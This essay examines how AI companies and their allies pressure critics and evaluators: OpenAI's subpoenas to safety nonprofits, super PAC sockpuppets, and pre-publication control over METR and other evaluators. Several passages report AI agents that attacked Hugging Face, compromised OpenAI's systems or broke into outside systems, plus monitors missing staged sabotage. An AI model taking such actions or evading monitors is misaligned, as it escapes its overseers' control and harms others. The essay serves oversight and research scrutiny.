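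Judges do enforce subpoenas. In October 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, to hand over a memo and testify again in Musk's lawsuit, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

A *SLAPP*, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a lawsuit brought mainly to burden a speaker with the cost and worry of defending it. Typically, a company sues a critic for defamation with little hope of winning but a good chance of exhausting the critic. Many states have laws against SLAPPs. In California, the critic can ask the court to strike the claim at the start, and the company must then show a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, it normally pays the critic's legal fees.

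A subpoena to a third party is not a SLAPP, because nobody is suing the recipient, who doesn't risk having to pay damages. That makes it less frightening than a libel suit, or even the threat of one, like the one the nonprofit Nonlinear made over a LessWrong post in 2023. But California's quick procedure for dismissing SLAPPs works only against legal claims, and a subpoena contains none. To challenge it, the recipient has to rely on the ordinary rules about burden and relevance, and usually pays for the lawyer.

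### What OpenAI demanded

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024 over its move towards a for-profit structure. In February 2025 he offered to buy it for $97.4 billion. OpenAI countersued. That August a judge ruled that Musk had to face the allegation that he had tried to harm the company through a "sham bid" and public statements, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Musk had tried to enlist Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the bid, but that Zuckerberg did not join. So OpenAI had some reason to wonder who else Musk had approached.

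The known recipients, most of whom Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, lists together, were:

- Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees
- The Midas Project
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)
- Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses
- the San Francisco Foundation, a local charitable funder
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI
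- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

OpenAI also served some of their leaders personally.

Encode had worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowing at large AI developers. It had also supported some of Musk's arguments in his case by filing an *amicus brief*, a submission from an outsider who wants to advise the court. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Encode received another. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later posted the nine requests for documents, and Mowshowitz reprinted them in *OpenAI #15* on thezvi.

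| Request | What OpenAI wanted from Encode and Calvin | Limited to Musk and his associates? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2, 3 | Documents on coordination or contact over OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, also Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute |
| 4 | Documents on donations from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
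| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 bid | No, also any other bid for OpenAI |

Request 7 listed coordination with Musk as only one example of what it covered. It would also have covered an email to Encode from a legislator's aide who had never been in contact with Musk. Calvin said OpenAI was asking for his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

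On 19 August, a process server took a subpoena from OpenAI to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, who was away. OpenAI wanted the names of all the group's funders and every document it had about OpenAI's governance, but did not ask Johnston about SB 53. The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company that drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees. Full compliance would therefore have revealed to OpenAI who had been talking about it. OpenAI reportedly asked LASST about two other California bills, including one that might have blocked the company's restructuring.

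Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin told Field had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project, every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston said making an organisation uninsurable would be one way to constrain its speech. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this, and press coverage of the dispute contributed to it. Still, a watchdog without insurance is more vulnerable to future legal threats from any company.

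### How the courts ruled and what OpenAI received

There is no public ruling on whether the nonprofits had to comply. The closest decision concerns Musk's bid. A judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate the bid, but said in August that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by the end of the month, a magistrate judge had ruled that further discovery on the offer and any part Meta had played in it must wait. Meta had resisted in much the same way as the nonprofits, calling OpenAI's request "overly burdensome" and saying that OpenAI should ask the people who had joined the bid (Fortune, 2025).

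Calvin says the court chastised OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reads this as a rebuke for demands like those Encode received. That reading goes too far, because the decision was about the bid, not donors or legislation. It is fair to say that a judge who knew the case thought OpenAI was asking for too much.

OpenAI seems to have obtained little from the two groups whose cases are best known. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents, and Calvin says he never heard back. In Kwon's account, Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. As of October, Johnston had avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted. The other recipients have not said publicly what they handed over.

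Kwon wrote in October that discovery was closed and "that's that". OpenAI later defeated Musk at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). If OpenAI badly wanted to know who was funding Encode, it could have asked a judge to compel an answer, but there is no sign that it did. It may never have cared much about the answer, or its lawyers may have believed Encode's denial or expected to lose such a request.

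### Kwon's defence and Achiam's dissent

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was secretly behind its critics. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outsiders to file in support of Musk, which was surprising for a safety group, and that it had not fully disclosed its funding. The other groups had campaigned against the restructuring, as Musk had, and some were newly formed. He called subpoenas a routine step that carries no penalty, and said lawyers ask for "all" documents as an opening position and then negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to harmonise the bill with other standards.

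His last point needs qualification. During the negotiations, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin argues that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements. The letter was an attempt to weaken the bill that Encode was trying to pass, even if it can also be described as harmonisation.

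The dispute over how OpenAI served Calvin matters less. Kwon said the process server had called ahead to arrange a time, whereas Calvin told Field the visit surprised him so much that he fist-bumped the deputy. Subpoenas are ordinarily served at home, though this is unpleasant at dinner time. Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person before a judge let them use Federal Express (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*).

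Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas in a thread on X, which Goldman quotes. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with public facts and should avoid even seeming to target "the little guy". He thought OpenAI should have learned this from the scandal over its exit agreements, and he called Daniel Kokotajlo's conduct in it heroic.

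Achiam stayed at OpenAI and later became chief futurist before leaving. To the company's credit, there is no sign that it punished him for the post. It is less encouraging that someone so senior, whose job included advocating for the public, thought he might be risking his career.

### Were the subpoenas meant to intimidate?

The breadth of the requests is the best evidence that OpenAI meant them to discourage criticism. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He also suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who do this to everyone and had failed to supervise them. Kwon could have given that explanation in October and apologised, but he defended the requests as routine, which makes it harder to blame only the lawyers.

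Some of OpenAI's requests were more relevant to the lawsuit than others. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see why Musk's funding of nonprofits would matter to the case. But Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company's claims against Musk entitled it to evidence that he was harassing it, as long as its questions were narrow and well-founded. On that view, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid for Encode's work, helped to organise the open letter or helped with SB 53. It didn't need everything Encode had ever written about the bill, or the names of donors with no connection to Musk.

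Page is not neutral either, since he had worked with several of the recipients on another letter against the restructuring. But his point about the choice of targets can be checked. Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case, which Page said included funding information. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her next. He said LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs. All four groups had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk.

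OpenAI's theory that Musk was secretly funding opposition to the restructuring would lead to much the same list, though, because the restructuring's opponents would be the obvious people to ask. Musk had pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so it was reasonable to question that group. OpenAI also did not subpoena every critic. The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, had not reported receiving a subpoena.

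The theory is less convincing for some of the others. The San Francisco Foundation had already told OpenAI at a meeting that it had no relationship with Musk. Kwon thought it suspicious that The Midas Project had appeared so suddenly. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, which would put its founding around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, but that timing is weak evidence of a link to him. The group's tax filing showed an income of less than $75,000, which Johnston suggested was very little for a group funded by Musk.

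Critics also point to the timing of the subpoenas to Encode and The Midas Project, but it adds little to their case. The subpoenas arrived while legislators were debating SB 53 and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were considering the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Johnston suspected OpenAI might have wanted to bury its opponents in paperwork during those weeks. But the trial was due the following spring, and the judge had just let OpenAI's claims against Musk go forward, so almost any company in that position would have been sending out subpoenas in August.

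OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to ask some of these groups about Musk, and nobody has shown that its managers meant to frighten them. But that reason does not cover the requests for complete donor lists and for everything about a bill. OpenAI knew of the concern once Encode objected. By Calvin's account, the company neither narrowed nor withdrew its demands, and it still defended them two months later. If he is right, those requests amounted to suppression of criticism, even if nobody intended that. Grimmelmann noted that OpenAI could also have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

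The subpoenas did not silence Calvin or Johnston for good. Calvin kept quiet for several weeks so the story would not distract from SB 53, then told it after Newsom signed the bill. Any lasting effect is more likely to be on their sources. An OpenAI employee who wants to talk to a watchdog has to consider that the company may later demand the watchdog's messages.

### The campaign against Coxon

Much of the response to Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was plainly *counter-speech*, or answering speech with more speech, however rude or expensive. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned Coxon's claims and condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Others attacked Coxon's motives. Two days after the resignation, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*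 (Bolt, 2026) and announced in the headline that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Some AI enthusiasts called the resignation part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulations favouring the largest companies.

Coxon did have organised help. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the safety community for advice. They quickly spread his statements. Some were researchers at nonprofits, and some of those nonprofits have funders connected to effective altruism. But there is no evidence that anyone paid him to resign, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Having help also doesn't make his warning false. Evan Hubinger, who had no obvious reason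 to embarrass his own employer, said that Coxon was right.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the most detailed study of the backlash. It appeared in Model Republic, which the Midas Project publishes. Johnston himself received OpenAI's subpoena the year before, and he actively opposes the people he is writing about. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising the evaluator METR. All nine were long-standing, but they spiked just after the resignation.

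Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) or political groups the industry supports. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who think safety fears are industry hype. His data show who posted and when, but not whether anyone paid for or directed the posts, because a single thread with 173 million views would also provoke many people into replying at once. Because he searched for accounts promoting the backlash, it is also hard to say how much of the whole discussion came from those accounts.

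The White House's involvement deserves more attention than the memes. Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's post rejecting effective altruism. These posts were speech, and a president is entitled to an opinion, but people a government criticises also have to worry that it might investigate their nonprofits or cancel their contracts.

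### Leading the Future

One of the groups Johnston names is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it started with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's share was $25 million, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

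OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity and that the company neither funds nor directs the super PAC. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future but says he has no part in running it. In June 2026 the director of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied being one, and the director may have been loosely describing Brockman's donation. The documents and public statements show that senior people at OpenAI helped create and pay for Leading the Future. The claim that the company controls the super PAC is an inference, although Obsolete quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's.

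Evidence about the group's methods also varies in quality. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned about Build American AI's payments because she received an offer. Marketing agencies were proposing deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the dangers of Chinese AI. Johnston reported that a contractor for the nonprofit was using AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor.

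The evidence about the meme accounts is more circumstantial. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link Build American AI to an account called "Doomers are dumb" and to a supposed opponent, "Jonathan Doomer". The first appeared ten days after the nonprofit filed its founding papers, and the two began posting about AI on the same day. The timing is suspicious, but it can't show by itself who ran the accounts. If Build American AI ran both, it deceived people about who was speaking, which is wrong for a different reason than silencing a critic.

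Election spending is harder to classify. Leading the Future's strategy was to talk about subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). An advertisement that attacks a legislator over immigration because they want to regulate AI makes it politically riskier to hold their views on AI without responding to those views, and other legislators will notice. But voters still decide, and paying for political advertisements is normal in American elections.

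Leading the Future's opponents also spend money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money is not used in elections. Anthropic as a company therefore has a more direct tie to Public First's network than any documented between OpenAI as a company and Leading the Future. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. By October, Leading the Future was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and Hashim and Irwin judged that the safety groups' committees had become a major funding force.

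### The charge against the safety groups

Critics of the safety movement say that it does everything it complains about. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing system in which companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming results, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators. The report also says that the people who define the danger then propose themselves as referees.

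Much of this is true. The groups share funders, staff and friends, and an evaluator gains influence if the public thinks AI is dangerous. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk. But the description would fit almost any field in which experts warn about a hazard, including ones where the hazard was real. The article also discusses the METR leader's opinions about open borders, which have no bearing on whether METR reads a model's logs correctly.

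A sceptic accused Irreplaceable, a group that launched in August 2026 to organise protests against AI, of *astroturfing*, which means making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous movement. The group offered organisers $2,000 a week to help arrange walkouts at more than 100 colleges, and its public pages name no donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated there.

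Paying organisers is not deceptive when the job is advertised openly, and students who walk out may be sincere. It is still fair to criticise Irreplaceable for keeping its donors' names off its website, just as it is fair to criticise Build American AI for paying influencers to sound independent. People can consistently believe that Irreplaceable should name its donors and that OpenAI had no business demanding the names of Encode's. A group that declines to publish its funders loses some of its readers' trust. If OpenAI had won its full demands in court, it would have learned the names of everyone who had paid for Encode's work, including people who had never met Elon Musk.

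## Company control over what researchers and evaluators publish

An outsider who wants to test an unreleased model needs the company's permission, and the company can set conditions on what the outsider later writes. The main one is *pre-publication review*, a right to see, redact or approve a text before it appears. Some review is reasonable, because anyone who spends weeks inside an AI company will learn information valuable to its rivals. But review can also let a company remove whatever embarrasses it. Companies also decide what their own researchers may publish, and their terms of service let them end access for people who test models without permission.

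### Degrees of review

The weakest right is notice, which means the company receives the finished report a few days early and can prepare a response but can't change anything. A right of factual comment lets the company point out mistakes, and the evaluator decides what to do about them. A right of redaction lets the company remove specified information, such as a training method. A right of approval lets the company block publication until it accepts the whole text.

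A redaction misleads readers less if the evaluator may disclose it, because readers then know that something is missing. Readers are better informed still if the evaluator, who has seen the missing passage, can also say whether it affected the conclusions.

Suppose an evaluator spends a month testing the system a company uses to catch AI agents that misbehave. The draft report describes how the company generates its training tasks, which is a trade secret. It also reports that the monitoring system missed 18 of 60 staged sabotage attempts (30%), which is embarrassing because the company has told customers the system catches nearly everything. The company replies that someone had switched the monitor off during six of the attempts the evaluator counted as misses. The evaluator confirms this in the logs, so the correct figure is 12 of 54 (22%).

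| Company's right | Trade secret | Embarrassing finding | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Appears | "18 of 60" | Everything, including a mistake and a secret |
| Factual comment | Appears, unless the evaluator agrees to cut it | "12 of 54" | The correct figure |
| Redaction of trade secrets, with disclosure | Cut and marked | "12 of 54" | The correct figure, and that the missing passage doesn't affect it |
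| Redaction of anything confidential, without disclosure | Cut | "Some attempts" | That the monitor is imperfect, but not how bad it is or that the evaluator had a figure |
| Approval of the whole text | Cut | Whatever the company accepts | A reassuring report, or no report at all |

If a company only gets notice of a report and a chance to comment before publication, the evaluator still decides whether to publish the company's secrets, so the company can fairly ask for a right to redact them. But if the contract lets it redact anything "confidential", it can remove unpublished test results on the same grounds as details of its training method.

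An evaluator stops being independent once the company can change or hide a finding without readers knowing. In the table, this threshold falls between the third and fourth rows. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish is never independent, because even if the company accepts every word, the evaluator wrote the report knowing the company could refuse.

### METR's terms with OpenAI and Anthropic

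METR has worked under several of these arrangements and usually tells readers which one applied. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and said this requirement had not applied to any other report on its website. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote on LessWrong that the material removed from the report was details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

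In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve this post too. METR had made 17 recommendations, within scope limits that OpenAI set.

Neither post was independent by the test above. METR's candour reduces the damage, since readers know to be careful. But they can't compare the drafts, so they have to take METR's word that the cuts were harmless.

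Anthropic gave METR a different role the same month, asking it to check the company's redactions to a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR (2025) reviewed the unredacted report and judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. While METR was reviewing part of a later Anthropic risk report, the company planned changes to that report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Keeping both versions public takes little effort and lets readers see whether a reviewer became gentler after talking to the company.

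METR also negotiated better terms for a larger project in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and examine unpublished evidence about whether the companies could lose control of their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the exercise is not tied to product releases. That should make it harder for a company to use a launch date to hurry or delay a finding.

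#### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a harder test because the subject was already embarrassing for OpenAI. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything the investigators learned was non-public, including what the agents had done, so OpenAI could in principle have removed most of their findings.

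OpenAI seems to have used the right sparingly. METR sent it a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. At the top of the report, the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The edits to emphasis and tone are more worrying than the missing figures, because they can't be marked in the text.

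OpenAI had more influence through the choice of questions, because it didn't need to redact findings on subjects the investigators weren't allowed to examine. The agreement limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. METR lists what was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned remedies were. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, but the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

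There were good reasons for a narrow scope, since OpenAI was still dealing with the incident and three people couldn't have examined everything. When the investigators complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. In its technical report, OpenAI said that METR and Redwood would publish an "independent report", which is only partly accurate. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for their experiments. They reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI chose the questions and could remove the evidence.

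Anthropic offered METR more access in September 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Letting employees share confidential information is important, given that Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

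The agreement was useful even before METR reported anything, because having to hand records to an outsider made Anthropic look at them again. In July, the company had announced three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting transcripts to send to METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

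### The dispute of October 2026

Generous access is of limited use to the public if evaluators can't publish what they find. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Under the plan, each company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

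Amodei wrote that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported that both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of them.

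Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' answers confirm part of the story. Anthropic said the description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, so it may be accurate about some. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

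Anthropic's answer therefore puts new evaluators in the bottom row of the table and established ones near the top. Where OpenAI's answer puts evaluators depends on what the company counts as confidential. OpenAI twice required approval of METR's text in 2025, so it would be improving on its past practice if it did what its statement says.

The companies worry about people as well as documents, because an embedded evaluator might learn how a company trains its next model and then take a job with a rival or carry the knowledge to the next assignment. Reuters reports that two precautions are under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators as they work, and barring an evaluator embedded in one company from working in another at the same time.

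These precautions would protect secrets without giving the company a say over the text, but both have drawbacks. Employees will be less frank with a colleague listening. A ban on working at two companies would be easier to accept if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have compared four companies in a single report, and few other groups have the skill to do so.

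The hardest disagreements are about facts that are both confidential and relevant to safety. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such facts lead to arguments and redactions. The contract that Reuters saw gives the company the final say, because it can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A neutral person bound to secrecy could read the disputed passage and decide whether less specific wording would do, so that neither side would have to trust the other's motives.

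In September, evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They wanted control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that the companies signed later that month supported independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, so the companies could still set the terms. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", which is consistent with METR's footnote to its Hugging Face report.

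The dispute did not stop the publication of critical reports. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and a Redwood researcher had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. OpenAI evidently tolerates some embarrassing findings. But METR is well known and had published similar work before the dispute, so its experience is weak evidence of how the companies treat a small firm whose absence would go unnoticed.

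### Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty

On 18 September, Anthropic named a newcomer, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Its staff will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the goals Anthropic intends. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to follow decisions about training and release, speak directly to employees and identify the company's blind spots. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

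Accenture also does a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, though the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

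The evaluators' letter, published the same day, asked that embedded evaluators have no other "significant commercial business" with the companies they examine. Accenture doesn't meet that condition, and it wouldn't meet the one in Anthropic's own proposal for regulation either. The Decoder reports that the proposal would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system would keep them from seeking out a lenient one.

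Anthropic can reasonably answer that somebody has to start before the law and the funding exist. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which is a lot for a nonprofit but much less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. Anthropic was also discussing an embedded evaluation role for METR, which METR would fund itself. A large consultancy can supply staff and security that a nonprofit can't.

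Payment can bias any evaluator, but Faculty's right to publish matters just as much. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it has the right to approve Faculty's reports. Faculty, which has a closer view of the company than any other evaluator, would then have the least freedom to describe it, at least at first. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic could make Faculty's reports easier to trust by publishing the contract's terms on redaction and approval, with a date when the right of approval ends.

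### Research inside the companies

Employees have a much weaker claim to publish their work than outside evaluators do. The company pays for the research and owns it, and few people expect a business to give away its best ideas. But for years, AI companies let their researchers publish freely, partly to attract good ones. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

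The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former researchers described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some also said the company had blocked research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rival models. Google DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that the changes were meant to help researchers who had wasted time on papers that would never be approved, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

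Unlike an embargo on new methods, blocking an unflattering comparison does not protect trade secrets. If the company would have published the same comparison had Gemini won, it was suppressing criticism. But the report also cites an employee who said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act towards OpenAI. Perhaps managers were nervous about any paper that could start a quarrel. The person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security vulnerabilities, and said it gave affected companies time to fix a flaw before publishing.

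Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company that September, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the economic research team was drifting from real research towards advocacy for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, since it was putting AI into the world. OpenAI told Wired that its economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption, and that it had expanded the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist.

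The two accounts are compatible, because every paper a company publishes can be rigorous while the collection as a whole misleads. Suppose a team finishes twelve studies, and six find that AI creates jobs while six find that it destroys them. The company publishes all six that found job creation and two that found job losses. Readers see that 75% of the published studies found job creation, when only half of all the studies did. No individual author has done anything wrong, and a reviewer who checked each published paper would find no error.

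Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they know the results, so that others notice if a trial's results are never published. OpenAI could do the same for its economic studies, and Google DeepMind for comparisons between its models and others. A registry would reveal that a study exists without revealing its methods. A company could also use it to disprove a false accusation, which it can't do with a general assurance about rigour.

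### Testing without permission

Researchers can do some work on publicly available models without special access. But testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon requires asking it to, and terms of service commonly forbid such requests, along with attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The company's software may flag the tester as a criminal and suspend the account, and the tester may lose other work that depends on it. The tester also risks a lawsuit, which is less likely than a suspension but more frightening.

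*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), by the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account. The company may have been enforcing its rules against infringing images, but the bans shut out someone who was publishing embarrassing evidence about its product.

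Bans also deter people who haven't been banned. A doctoral student who needs a year of access to a model for a thesis may avoid the tests most likely to trigger a suspension, even though those tests are often the most useful for safety.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. (*Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. To provide it, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or at least give reasons for suspensions and run a fair appeals process. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting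 the proposal.

The companies' best objection is that criminals will call themselves researchers, and a model can't distinguish the two from a question about nerve agents. The proposal deals with this by judging people on their conduct, such as whether they reported the flaw, avoided harming anyone and protected private data. A company could still suspend a suspicious account while it investigates. Vetting by an outside body would also prevent companies from choosing their own critics, although independent journalists and artists like Southen might struggle to qualify.

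Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Longpre and colleagues noted that, in response to an early draft of their paper, OpenAI had extended its legal safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Anthropic and Meta also had policies protecting security researchers at the time, but reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a critic who had just embarrassed either company could not be sure of protection.

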